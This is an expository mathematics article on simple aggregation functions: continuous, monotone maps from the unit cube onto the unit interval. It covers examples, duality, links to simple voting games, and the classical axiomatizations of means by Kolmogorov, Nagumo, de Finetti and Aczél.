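# Simple aggregation functions: monotone, continuous maps from the unit cube to the unit interval

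## Definition and first examples

A simple aggregation function is a rule that turns several numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number between 0 and 1. The inputs might be the scores that a panel of experts gives to a proposal, and the output the panel's overall score. The inputs might also be the fault levels of a machine's parts, and the output the condition of the whole machine. The source of each input is called an agent, which can be a voter, an expert, a criterion or a component. Averages and medians are the most familiar simple aggregation functions, but the class also includes products, minima, maxima and many functions with no name.

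The term comes from Sascha Kurz, a mathematician at the University of Bayreuth who works on voting power. *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* (Kurz, 2018) uses these functions to study how much each agent matters when a group picks a point on a scale instead of voting yes or no. Kurz's other papers call much the same objects continuous simple games or interval simple games. The functions are much older than the name, and researchers in the theory of means, voting theory, utility theory and fuzzy measurement each arrived at some of them separately.

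### The definition

Let n be the number of agents and write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the list of their inputs. For two lists, x ≤ y means that xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every agent i. A simple aggregation function is a map f: [0,1]ⁿ → [0,1] with these properties:

- f is surjective: for every c in [0,1] there is some x with f(x) = c.
- f is continuous.
- f is weakly monotone: x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y).

A simple aggregation function can output any value in [0,1], varies continuously with its inputs, and never decreases when they increase. Using the unit interval loses no generality, because the substitution x ↦ (x − a)/(b − a) converts a scale from a to b into [0,1].

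"Weakly" means that the output may stay the same when an input rises. For example, the capped sum min(x₁ + x₂, 1) belongs to the class even though it equals 1 at both (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7). The phrase has a second meaning in the literature. Wilkin and Beliakov (2014), in *Weakly monotone averaging functions*, call a function weakly monotonic if it does not fall when all inputs rise by the same amount, which is a much weaker condition than the one above.

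If a monotone function f is surjective, then f(0, …, 0) = 0 and f(1, …, 1) = 1. By surjectivity, some list a has f(a) = 0. Since (0, …, 0) ≤ a, monotonicity gives f(0, …, 0) ≤ f(a) = 0, so f(0, …, 0) = 0. Similarly, some list b has f(b) = 1, and since b ≤ (1, …, 1), monotonicity gives f(1, …, 1) ≥ f(b) = 1, so f(1, …, 1) = 1.

The converse holds for continuous maps. Suppose f is continuous with f(0, …, 0) = 0 and f(1, …, 1) = 1, and let g(t) = f(t, …, t) be the output when every agent has the same value t. Then g is continuous with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value in [0, 1], and f is surjective. A simple aggregation function is therefore equivalently a continuous, weakly monotone map with f(0, …, 0) = 0 and f(1, …, 1) = 1, and this definition is easier to use.

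The two boundary values correspond to conditions on voting rules. In an earlier paper, *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2013), Kurz requires a yes-or-no rule to reject a proposal that nobody supports and accept one that everybody supports.

Most of the literature works with a larger class. Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues, in *Monograph*, an overview of their standard book on the subject, define an aggregation function on a closed interval by monotonicity and the two boundary values alone. They reason that if all inputs are at the bottom of the scale, the summary should be too, and likewise at the top, and that when inputs increase, the summary should increase or at worst stay constant. They require neither continuity nor surjectivity, although Kurz describes the usual definition as requiring surjectivity. Without continuity, the two definitions differ. For example, the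 smallest aggregation function on [0,1]ⁿ under Grabisch and colleagues' definition equals 1 when every input is 1 and 0 everywhere else, so it takes only two values and is not surjective.

Halaš, Mesiar and Pócs (2018), in *Generators of Aggregation Functions and Fuzzy Connectives*, give a construction that shows how many functions satisfy the usual definition, which does not require continuity. For two agents, the output is 0 when x₁ + x₂ < 1, 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1, and an arbitrary value in [0,1] at each point of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The result is always monotone, because moving between two points on that line lowers one input and raises the other, so monotonicity places no condition on how their values compare. There are therefore as many aggregation functions in the usual sense as there are functions from [0,1] to itself. There are only as many simple aggregation functions, which are continuous,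 as there are real numbers, because the values of a continuous function at points with rational coordinates determine it everywhere.

Kurz adds continuity because the importance measures in the 2018 paper are integrals, and continuity guarantees that they exist. The condition is convenient but not essential. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2019) drops it and keeps monotonicity and the boundary values.

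### What each condition excludes

A constant function such as f(x) = ½ is continuous and weakly monotone, and only surjectivity rules it out. Surjectivity also excludes (x₁ + x₂)/4, which depends on both agents' reports but reaches only ½ when both report 1.

The standard example of a rule that continuity excludes is a threshold rule, which outputs 1 if the average input is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. With two agents, (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 and (0.49, 0.5) gives 0. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) justifies continuity as protection against a chaotic reaction to a small change in the inputs. The threshold rule also misses every value strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not isolate the effect of continuity. A better example is the nilpotent minimum, which *Aggregation Functions. Means* (Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues, 2010) uses to illustrate a discontinuous aggregation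 function. It equals min(x₁, x₂) when x₁ + x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise. It is monotone, and it is onto because (1, t) gives t for every t, but (0.5, 0.5) gives 0 while (0.51, 0.5) gives 0.5.

Continuity rules out jumps but does not limit how steeply a function can rise. For example, the geometric mean √(x₁x₂) is a simple aggregation function, but it rises from 0 at (0, 1) to 0.1 at (0.01, 1), ten times the change in the input. The ratio of output change to input change has no upper bound near zero. Ensuring that small input errors produce comparably small output errors therefore requires a stronger condition than Kurz's.

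For monotonicity the counterexample should be continuous and onto, and should fall somewhere. Grabisch and colleagues supply one that looks like a perfectly sensible average. Give each input x the weight 2x + 1, so that high values count for more, and take the weighted average:

f(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁² + 2x₂² + x₁ + x₂) / (2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2).

When both inputs equal t, the output is t, so the function is onto. With x₂ fixed at 1, the output is 0.75 at x₁ = 0 and about 0.743 at x₁ = 0.1. Raising agent 1's score lowers the result here because it also increases the weight on that score, which is still far below the average.

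Wilkin and Beliakov argue that non-monotone functions should not be excluded for some purposes. Their simplest example is the mode, the most frequent value. The mode of (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3) is 3, but if the two 1s rise to 2, the mode drops to 2. They also point out that in image processing, a single pixel brighter than its neighbours may be noise, and a good filter need not brighten the region in response. They grant, however, that in decision problems an increase in one criterion should not lower the overall score. Simple aggregation functions are used for such problems in voting and evaluation, so monotonicity is an appropriate condition there.

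Monotonicity can still fail where one expects it to hold. Kurz offers the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion formation as an example of a simple aggregation function "except possibly continuity". In that model, each agent repeatedly moves to the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of their own. With two agents and a distance of 0.35, opinions that start at (0.2, 0.5) both end at 0.35. If they start at (0.2, 0.6), the agents are too far apart to influence each other and neither moves, so there is no single final opinion to serve as the output. If the output is taken to be agent 1's final opinion, then raising agent 2's initial opinion from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the output from 0.35 to 0.2, so monotonicity fails along with continuity.

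### What the definition allows

The output of a simple aggregation function need not lie between the smallest and largest inputs. The product x₁x₂ is continuous and monotone and has the right boundary values, but at (½, ½) it gives ¼, which is lower than either input. This is reasonable if the inputs are the probabilities that two independent components work and the machine needs both, but it would be an odd way to summarize two examiners' marks.

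Functions that never exceed the smallest input are called conjunctive, since they behave like a logical "and": the output is high only if all inputs are high. Functions that never drop below the largest input, such as the capped sum, are called disjunctive and behave like "or". A function is internal if it stays between the smallest and the largest input. With an internal function, such as an ordinary average, a good score on one criterion can offset a poor score on another. Many functions fit none of these descriptions.

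Internality has a simpler equivalent. A function is idempotent if f(t, …, t) = t for every t, so that when all agents agree the output is what they agree on. For monotone functions, idempotent and internal mean the same thing. To prove it, let m be the smallest and M the largest entry of x. Then (m, …, m) ≤ x ≤ (M, …, M), and monotonicity with idempotence gives

m = f(m, …, m) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(M, …, M) = M.

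Conversely, if f is internal and all inputs equal t, then the output must also equal t. Only the first half of the argument uses monotonicity, and the assumption is necessary there. Marichal quotes an example from Ricci, which for three agents is x₃ + (x₃ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂). It returns t when all inputs are t, but at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) it gives 2, which is outside the unit interval.

Every idempotent function is surjective, since it maps (t, …, t) to t. A function that is not idempotent can often be made so. Let d(t) = f(t, …, t) be the output when all agents report t. If d is strictly increasing, it has an inverse, and applying that inverse to the output of f gives an idempotent function. For the product of two inputs, d(t) = t², so the inverse is the square root and the resulting function is the geometric mean.

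The definition allows a function to ignore some agents. Agent i is null if changing xᵢ never changes the output, and a dictator if the output depends on xᵢ alone. In f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, agent 1 is a dictator and agent 2 is null. The output can differ from the dictator's report. In f(x₁, x₂) = x₁², agent 1 is also a dictator, but a report of 0.5 produces 0.25. If the function is also idempotent, the output equals the dictator's report. At least one agent must not be null, because a function in which all agents are null is constant.

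An application may require conditions beyond those in the definition. Anonymous voting, for instance, needs symmetry, meaning that exchanging the reports of any two agents leaves the output unchanged.

### New functions from old ones

Simple aggregation functions combine freely. Suppose A takes k inputs, B₁, …, Bₖ each take the same n inputs, and all of them are simple aggregation functions. Define

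C(x) = A(B₁(x), …, Bₖ(x)).

If x ≤ y, then Bⱼ(x) ≤ Bⱼ(y) for every j, and so C(x) ≤ C(y). C is continuous because a composition of continuous functions is continuous. When all inputs are 0, every Bⱼ is 0, so A is also 0. Likewise, when all inputs are 1, every Bⱼ is 1, so A is also 1. By the equivalent definition, C is a simple aggregation function.

Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregation functions*, state this rule for aggregation functions in general and note that convex combinations are a special case. If A is a weighted mean with weights λ and 1 − λ, then C is λf + (1 − λ)g. If A is the maximum or minimum of two numbers, then C is max{f, g} or min{f, g}. Closure under these two operations is a lemma in Kurz's paper. The 2011 survey also covers a version in which the inner functions apply to separate groups of agents, for example when regional committees each choose a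 figure and a central body combines them.

If the outer function A and the inner functions Bⱼ are all idempotent, so is their composition, because when all agents report t, every Bⱼ returns t, and so A does too. *On generating of idempotent aggregation functions on finite lattices* (2018) states this as a lemma for more general ordered scales. Algebraists call a family of functions a clone if it is closed under composition and contains the projections, which are the functions that return one of their inputs. *On the clone of aggregation functions on bounded lattices* (2018) uses this idea to build all aggregation functions on a finite scale from a short list of generators.

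Closure gives quick proofs that particular functions belong to the class. The median of three numbers can be written as

min{max(x₁, x₂), max(x₁, x₃), max(x₂, x₃)}.

The projections x₁, x₂ and x₃ are simple aggregation functions, so their pairwise maxima are too, and so is the minimum of those maxima.

Without the continuity requirement, the class of monotone, surjective functions would not be closed under maximum. Let f(x₁, x₂) equal x₁ when x₂ = 0 and 1 when x₂ > 0, and let g be the same function with the agents exchanged. Both are monotone and onto, but max{f, g} is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 everywhere else, so it is not onto. Even with continuity, the class is closed only under maxima of finitely many functions. For one agent, the roots x, √x, ∛x and so on all belong to the class, but their supremum is 0 at x = 0 and 1 for x > 0.

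The remaining operation turns the scale upside down. The dual of f is

fᵈ(x) = 1 − f(1 − x₁, …, 1 − xₙ).

The dual of f, fᵈ(x) = 1 − f(1 − x), restates the same rule for people who measure "how bad" instead of "how good". Raising x lowers 1 − x, which cannot raise f(1 − x), so it cannot lower fᵈ(x). The dual is continuous because f is, and it has the required boundary values because fᵈ(0, …, 0) = 1 − f(1, …, 1) = 0 and fᵈ(1, …, 1) = 1 − f(0, …, 0) = 1. Taking the dual twice gives back f.

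The dual of the minimum is the maximum. The dual of the conjunctive function x₁x₂ is the disjunctive function 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which is ¾ at (½, ½). In the machine example, the product is the chance that both components work, and its dual is the chance that at least one does. A weighted mean is its own dual, so it makes no difference whether examiners record marks gained or marks lost.

### Four rules at one input

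Suppose three agents report x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). Standard functions for aggregating their reports include a weighted mean, a weighted median, a weighted sum of squares and a product of powers.

With weights (2, 1, 2), the weighted mean is (2·0.2 + 1·0.5 + 2·0.9)/5 = 0.54. The weighted median is the first report, from lowest to highest, at which the running total of the weights exceeds half their sum, or 2.5. The running total is 2 at 0.2 and 3 at 0.5, so the weighted median is 0.5. The general definition adds a convention for exact ties.

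The other two examples come from Kurz. The sum (x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²)/6 gives (0.04 + 0.5 + 2.43)/6 = 0.495, and the product x₁x₂²x₃³ gives 0.2 · 0.25 · 0.729 ≈ 0.036. The table also lists the output when all three agents report ½, and the value of the dual function at the original input.

| Function | At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) | At (½, ½, ½) | Dual at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, weights (2, 1, 2) | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
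| Weighted median, weights (2, 1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²)/6 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.805 |
| x₁x₂²x₃³ | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.9998 |

The mean and the median differ because the mean depends on distances and the median on order. If agent 3 moves from 0.9 to 1, the mean rises to 0.58 and the median stays at 0.5. Marichal distinguishes ordinal scales, on which only the order of the numbers has meaning, from cardinal scales, on which distances also have meaning, and advises using only comparisons, as medians do, to aggregate on an ordinal scale. Squaring every report keeps the order, so on an ordinal scale it only relabels the reports, which become (0.04, 0.25, 0.81). The weighted median becomes 0.25, which is the square of the old median and still agent 2's report. The weighted mean becomes 0.39, which is not the square of the old mean, since the square of 0.54 is about 0.29.

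The weights (2, 1, 2) change the mean, which would be about 0.533 instead of 0.54 with equal weights. They do not affect the median, because any two of the three agents hold more than half of the total weight, as they would with equal weights. The weighted median therefore equals the ordinary median for every input.

The sum of squares and the product give low results mostly because they are not idempotent. Three reports of ½ yield ¼ under the first and 1/64 under the second, so it makes little sense to compare 0.495 and 0.036 directly with the mean. The repair described above makes them comparable. The square root of the sum of squares is about 0.70, and the sixth root of the product is about 0.58, while the weighted mean with the same weights (1, 2, 3) is 0.65. These values still differ because squaring stretches the upper part of the scale, which gives high reports more influence, while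 multiplication gives more influence to low ones. A single report of 0 makes the product 0 regardless of the other reports.

### Yes-or-no rules

Kurz modelled simple aggregation functions on simple games, an older object from game theory. A simple game is a rule for a yes-or-no vote. For each set S of agents, called a coalition, it determines whether the proposal passes when exactly the members of S vote yes. Formally, it is a map v from the subsets of N = {1, …, n} to {0, 1} that is surjective and monotone, so extra supporters never turn acceptance into rejection. A coalition S is winning if v(S) = 1 and losing otherwise. As before, surjectivity and monotonicity together imply that the empty coalition loses and the coalition of all agents wins.

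Many such rules use weights. In the weighted game [q; w₁, …, wₙ], a coalition wins when its members' weights total at least the quota q. In [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], for example, agent 1 has two votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. The winning coalitions with no member to spare are agent 1 with any one partner, which gives {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, and the other three agents together, {2,3,4}. No agent is null, and none is a dictator, since even agent 1 has only two votes.

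The four agents' weights in this game add up to 5, so when the agents split into two camps, exactly one camp has a weight of 3 or more. A simple game is called constant-sum if exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins. The same argument works for any integer weights with an odd sum if the quota is half the sum plus ½. Otherwise, the property can fail. Under [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], both sides of a two-against-two split lose. Under [2; 1, 1, 1, 1], both sides win, so two rival pairs could overturn each other's decisions. Constant-sum games are also called self-dual because each equals its dual, the game in which a coalition S wins when its complement loses in the original.

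An agent with positive weight can still have no influence on the outcome. In Kurz's example [7; 5, 4, 3, 1], any two of the first three agents reach the quota, and agent 4 never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Agent 4 is therefore null, and the game is identical to [2; 1, 1, 1, 0].

Some simple games cannot be represented by weights. Suppose there are four agents and a coalition wins exactly when it contains {1,2} or {3,4}. If the game had weights and a quota q, both pairs would reach the quota, so the total weight would be at least 2q. But {1,3} and {2,4} lose, so the same total would be less than 2q. Still, every simple game is an intersection of weighted games, meaning that a coalition wins exactly when it wins every one of the weighted games. To construct them, take for each losing coalition T the game in which a coalition wins if it has at least one member outside T. This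 game is weighted, with weight 1 for agents outside T, weight 0 for agents inside it and quota 1. Each losing coalition T loses its own game because it has no member outside itself, while a winning coalition wins all of these games because, by monotonicity, it cannot be contained in a losing one.

A simple game assigns values only to the corners of the cube [0,1]ⁿ, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. A simple aggregation function assigns a value to every point of the cube. The weighted median with weights (2, 1, 1, 1) agrees with the game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] at every corner, because its output there is 1 exactly when the agents reporting 1 have a total weight of at least 3. Different aggregation functions can extend the same game. For two agents who must both consent, min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂ give the same result for every yes-or-no vote, but at (½, ½) the first gives ½ and the second gives ¼.

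## Weighted means and their axioms, 1821 to 1948

In his 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse de l'École royale polytechnique*, Cauchy defined an average of several numbers as "a new quantity between the smallest and the largest" of them, in the translation by Bradley and Sandifer (*Cauchy's Cours d'analyse*, 2009). Unequal numbers therefore have infinitely many averages. Cauchy wrote M(a, b) for any number between a and b, and M(0, ∞) for any positive number. For a monotone rule, Cauchy's condition is equivalent to idempotence.

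The weighted arithmetic mean Σ wᵢxᵢ, with non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to 1, meets Cauchy's condition because it is monotone and idempotent. The minimum, the median and the geometric mean also meet it, so the condition is no reason to prefer one of these rules to another.

In 1929 the Italian mathematician Oscar Chisini proposed choosing the average by its purpose. As Grabisch and colleagues recount, he started from a function F of the data and defined the mean as the number M that leaves F unchanged when it replaces every input, so that F(M, …, M) = F(x₁, …, xₙ). Suppose a cyclist rides three one-kilometre stretches at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 kilometres a minute, and F is the total time. The ride takes 5 + 2 + 1.11 = 8.11 minutes. Riding at a constant speed of 3/8.11 ≈ 0.370 kilometres a minute, the harmonic mean of the three speeds, would take just as long. M is the arithmetic mean if F is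 the sum of the inputs, and the geometric mean if F is their product.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist, objected in 1931 that Chisini's mean does not satisfy Cauchy's condition for some functions F. With Ricci's function x₃ + (x₃ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂), for example, the mean of (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) would be 2. Grabisch and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring F to be monotone and its diagonal F(t, …, t) to be strictly increasing and to take every value that F takes. The user still has to supply F. The alternative is to list the properties a mean should have and work out which functions have them all.

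### Additivity

A function f is additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) whenever x, y and x + y all lie in the cube. If each examiner's mark is the sum of a written mark and an oral mark, an additive rule gives the same figure whether the panel aggregates the total marks or aggregates the two parts separately and adds the results. The maximum is not additive. It is 0.5 at both (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), so additivity would require it to be 1 at their sum, (0.5, 0.5), but it is 0.5 there too.

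**Theorem.** If f: [0,1]ⁿ → ℝ is weakly monotone and additive, and f(1, …, 1) = 1, then f is a weighted arithmetic mean with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

To prove it, let φᵢ(t) be the output when agent i reports t and everyone else reports 0. Any list x is the sum of n lists that each contain one agent's report and zeros elsewhere, and every partial sum stays in the cube. Additivity therefore gives

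f(x) = φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ).

Each φᵢ satisfies φ(s + t) = φ(s) + φ(t) as long as s + t ≤ 1. Write wᵢ = φᵢ(1). Adding 1/m to itself m times gives φᵢ(1/m) = wᵢ/m, and adding k copies of that gives φᵢ(k/m) = wᵢk/m. So φᵢ(r) = wᵢr for every fraction r. If t is irrational, take fractions r < t < s. By monotonicity,

wᵢr = φᵢ(r) ≤ φᵢ(t) ≤ φᵢ(s) = wᵢs,

and letting r and s approach t gives φᵢ(t) = wᵢt. Hence f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The weights are non-negative because φᵢ(1) ≥ φᵢ(0) = 0, and they sum to 1 because f(1, …, 1) = 1. ∎

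The equation φ(s + t) = φ(s) + φ(t) is named after Cauchy, who solved it in the same textbook for continuous functions on the whole line. His argument for fractions was the same, but he used continuity where the proof above uses monotonicity. Some such assumption is necessary, because the axiom of choice gives an additive function φ on the real numbers with φ(1) = 1 and φ(√2) = 0. This function satisfies φ(q) = q for every fraction q, so φ(0.41) = 0.41 and φ(0.42) = 0.42, yet at √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 it equals 0 − 1 = −1. It is therefore not monotone, since a monotone function with these values at 0.41 and 0.42 would lie between them at √2 − 1.

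If f takes values only in [0,1], as a simple aggregation function does, even the assumption of monotonicity is redundant. Each φᵢ is then non-negative, so φᵢ(s + t) = φᵢ(s) + φᵢ(t) ≥ φᵢ(t), and raising an input cannot lower the output. This rules out the irregular solutions, which all take negative values somewhere.

The theorem is correct but gives little reason to use a weighted mean. Marichal warns against characterisations whose conditions already contain the result, and additivity nearly does. Someone who doubts that scores should be added up will probably doubt additivity too.

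### The Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem

In 1930 Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow and Mitio Nagumo in Japan independently published axioms that do not mention addition. Their object is a sequence of functions, one for each group size: M₁(x₁) = x₁, M₂(x₁, x₂), M₃(x₁, x₂, x₃) and so on. They require the following of every Mₙ:

- Mₙ is continuous.
- Mₙ is symmetric, so exchanging two agents' reports changes nothing.
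- Mₙ is strictly increasing: if one report rises and the others stay the same, the mean rises.
- Mₙ is idempotent.
- The sequence is decomposable: if m = Mₖ(x₁, …, xₖ) is the mean of the first k reports, then Mₙ(x₁, …, xₖ, xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ) = Mₙ(m, …, m, xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ), with m repeated k times.

**Theorem (Kolmogorov and Nagumo).** A sequence satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a continuous, strictly monotone function g such that, for every n,

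Mₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) = g⁻¹( (g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)) / n ).

Mathematicians call such a function a quasi-arithmetic mean and g its generator. The function applies g to every report, takes the ordinary average, and applies the inverse of g to the result.

The decomposability axiom links the different group sizes. Under it, replacing every report in a subgroup with the subgroup's mean leaves the overall mean unchanged, so a statistician needs to know only the subgroup's size and mean. Marichal points out that this amounts to requiring the overall mean to stay the same whenever some reports change but their own mean does not. The subgroup's mean must be counted once for each member. For (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the arithmetic mean of the first two reports is 0.35, and the mean of (0.35, 0.35, 0.9) is 0.533, the same as before. If 0.35 counted only once, the result would be (0.35 + 0.9)/2 = 0.625. A rule for which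 counting the subgroup's mean once is enough is associative, and Marichal reports Aczél's result that no continuous, strictly increasing and idempotent function is associative.

It is easy to check that quasi-arithmetic means satisfy the axioms, but the converse is harder because it requires finding g from the means alone. On [0,1], decomposability suggests a way to find g by counting. Let φ(k/n) be the mean when k of n agents report 1 and the others report 0.

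First, φ must give equal fractions the same value. A group of four with two 1s splits into two pairs, each with a 1 and a 0. Replacing each pair's reports by their mean m leaves four copies of m, so the overall mean is m by idempotence. So 2/4 and 1/2 give the same value, and the same argument works for any fraction. Strict monotonicity makes φ strictly increasing, because with a common denominator a larger fraction means more 1s.

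If two agents report φ(1/4) and φ(3/4), repeating each report four times does not change their mean, by the argument just given. We can then replace the four copies of φ(1/4) with one 1 and three 0s, and the four copies of φ(3/4) with three 1s and one 0, without changing the mean. Four of the eight reports are now 1s, so the mean is φ(4/8) = φ(1/2). In general, if the reports are φ(r₁), …, φ(rₙ), their mean is φ((r₁ + … + rₙ)/n). This is the theorem's formula with g = φ⁻¹.

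It remains to show that φ has no jumps, so that g is defined on the whole interval. Aczél gives a short argument in *On Mean Values*. Suppose φ jumped from y₁ to y₂ at some point t. The mean of y₁ and y₂ lies strictly between them. Choose fractions u < t < v whose midpoint is not t, close enough to t that φ(u) is near y₁ and φ(v) is near y₂. Because the mean is continuous, the mean of φ(u) and φ(v), which is φ((u + v)/2), also lies strictly between y₁ and y₂. But φ is monotone, so it cannot take a value between y₁ and y₂ at any point other than t.

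The construction also gives the generator a concrete meaning. If g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, then g(x) is the share of 1s in a group of 1s and 0s whose mean is x. The quadratic mean, the square root of the average square, has g(x) = x², so it equals ½ when a quarter of the agents report 1 and the rest report 0. The values at 0 and 1 determine g, because every generator of the same mean has the form ag + b with a ≠ 0.

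### Some generators, and what happens at zero

The table shows four quasi-arithmetic means at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), with natural logarithms.

| Mean | g(x) | Transformed reports | Their average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 1/x | 5, 2, 1.111 | 2.704 | 0.370 |
| Geometric | log x | −1.609, −0.693, −0.105 | −0.803 | 0.448 |
| Arithmetic | x | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Quadratic | x² | 0.04, 0.25, 0.81 | 0.367 | 0.606 |

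All four are power means, with g(x) = xᵃ and exponents −1, 0, 1 and 2, where the geometric mean is the limit as a tends to 0. A larger exponent gives a higher mean unless the reports are all equal. The mean tends to the minimum, here 0.2, as the exponent tends to −∞, and to the maximum, 0.9, as it tends to +∞.

Nagumo also determined which quasi-arithmetic means are compatible with a change of scale. On the positive numbers, only the power means, including the geometric mean, are multiplied by c whenever every report is multiplied by c > 0. Only the arithmetic mean and the exponential means, whose generators are g(x) = eᵃˣ with a ≠ 0, rise by c whenever every report rises by c. The arithmetic mean is the only one with both properties. If the zero point and the unit of the scale are both arbitrary, as with temperatures in degrees Celsius, this is a better argument for the arithmetic mean than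 additivity.

If g generates a mean, then g(1 − x) generates its dual, the mean obtained by reversing the scale. The arithmetic mean is its own dual, but the geometric mean is not. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) the geometric mean is about 0.448, while its dual is 1 − (0.8 · 0.5 · 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.658. A panel that takes geometric means therefore has to decide whether to score merits or faults.

The geometric and harmonic means are both simple aggregation functions, but they also need care at zero, where log x and 1/x have no finite value. The geometric mean can be computed there from the formula (x₁x₂x₃)^(1/3), which is continuous on the closed cube. The harmonic mean of n reports never exceeds n times the smallest one, so it tends to 0 when any report does, and setting it to 0 there makes it continuous as well.

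However, they are no longer strictly increasing. The geometric mean is 0 at both (0, 0.5, 0.9) and (0, 0.6, 0.9), since a single report of 0 makes the mean 0. It therefore fails one of the Kolmogorov–Nagumo axioms on [0,1], although it satisfies all of them on (0,1]. The counting construction also fails for this reason. A group of 1s and 0s has geometric mean 0 unless everyone reports 1, so φ(r) = 0 for every fraction r below 1, and φ has no inverse. Power means with positive exponents have finite generators at 0 and do not have this problem.

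### Where weights come from

Symmetry gives every agent in the Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem the same weight. Without symmetry, the weights are still restricted, and the restriction depends on which subgroups decomposability covers. Suppose agents report in order and each counts twice as much as the one before, so that M₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂)/3 and M₃ = (x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃)/7. This rule is decomposable for neighbouring agents but not for agents 1 and 3. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), M₃ is 0.686. The mean of the first two reports is 0.4, and M₃(0.4, 0.4, 0.9) is also 0.686. But the mean of agents 1 and 3 is 0.667, and M₃(0.667, 0.5, 0.667) is 0.619.

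Marichal (1998), in *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom*, replaced symmetry and decomposability with a single, more general form of decomposability. If the mean of any subgroup can replace each of its members' reports, even when the members are not neighbours, symmetry follows from the other axioms. Means with unequal weights therefore need a different set of axioms.

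De Finetti's solution, in the 1931 paper that criticised Chisini, was to make the weights part of the input. The mean becomes a function of the values x₁, …, xₙ and of weights q₁, …, qₙ that sum to 1. De Finetti gave conditions under which it has the form

g⁻¹( q₁g(x₁) + … + qₙg(xₙ) ).

Each weight can be the share of a population that has a given value, so de Finetti's mean summarises a distribution instead of a list. The weights can also be probabilities. If x₁, …, xₙ are the possible prizes of a lottery and g is a person's utility function, the formula gives the certain prize that the person values as much as the lottery. With g(x) = √x, an even chance of 0.2 or 0.9 is worth about 0.487, less than the expected prize of 0.55. Muliere and Parmigiani (1993) trace the connection between de Finetti's theorem and the expected utility theories of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

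János Aczél, a Hungarian mathematician, went further in 1948 and obtained the weights from the axioms. Aczél also worked with a fixed number of agents, which suits simple aggregation functions better than a sequence does. A fixed group size leaves no room for decomposability, and Aczél replaced it with bisymmetry. For two agents this is the equation

M(M(a, b), M(c, d)) = M(M(a, c), M(b, d)).

If the four numbers are arranged in a square table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), bisymmetry means that aggregating each row and then the two results gives the same number as aggregating each column and then the two results. For n agents, the table has n rows and n columns.

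**Theorem (Aczél).** A function M of n variables is continuous, strictly increasing, idempotent and bisymmetric if and only if

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = g⁻¹( w₁g(x₁) + … + wₙg(xₙ) )

for some continuous, strictly monotone g and positive weights w₁, …, wₙ with sum 1. If M is also symmetric, the weights are equal.

For two agents Aczél first builds the generator of a symmetric mean by repeated halving. Set φ(0) = 0, φ(1) = 1 and φ(½) = M(0, 1), then φ(¼) = M(φ(0), φ(½)) and φ(¾) = M(φ(½), φ(1)), and continue. The values must fit together: the mean of φ(¼) and φ(¾), for example, must be φ(½). Write m for φ(½). Symmetry and bisymmetry give

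M(M(0, m), M(1, m)) = M(M(0, 1), M(m, m)) = M(m, m) = m,

as required.

If M is not symmetric, Aczél first builds a symmetric mean from it by repeatedly replacing the pair (x, y) with (M(x, y), M(y, x)). With M(x, y) = 0.7x + 0.3y, the pair (0, 1) becomes (0.3, 0.7), then (0.42, 0.58), then (0.468, 0.532), and both entries approach 0.5. The common limit is a symmetric, bisymmetric mean of x and y, so it has a generator g. By bisymmetry, g(M(x, y)) is then a linear function of g(x) and g(y), whose coefficients are the weights. With g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, the weight of agent 1 is g(M(1, 0)), the transformed output when agent 1 reports 1 and agent 2 reports 0.

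Aczél also solved the case without idempotence, where the sum inside g⁻¹ becomes p₁g(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ) + q with positive coefficients pᵢ and a constant q. For a strictly increasing simple aggregation function f, we can choose g so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Then q = 0 because f(0, …, 0) = 0, and the coefficients sum to 1 because f(1, …, 1) = 1. Every strictly increasing, bisymmetric simple aggregation function is therefore a weighted quasi-arithmetic mean, so idempotence need not be assumed.

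Bisymmetry is harder to defend than decomposability. Grabisch and colleagues find no good interpretation for it, because the table has to be square. They prefer a version for tables of any shape, which again needs a sequence of functions. For example, if several judges score several candidates, it is natural to ask that the overall average be the same whether one first averages each candidate's scores or each judge's.

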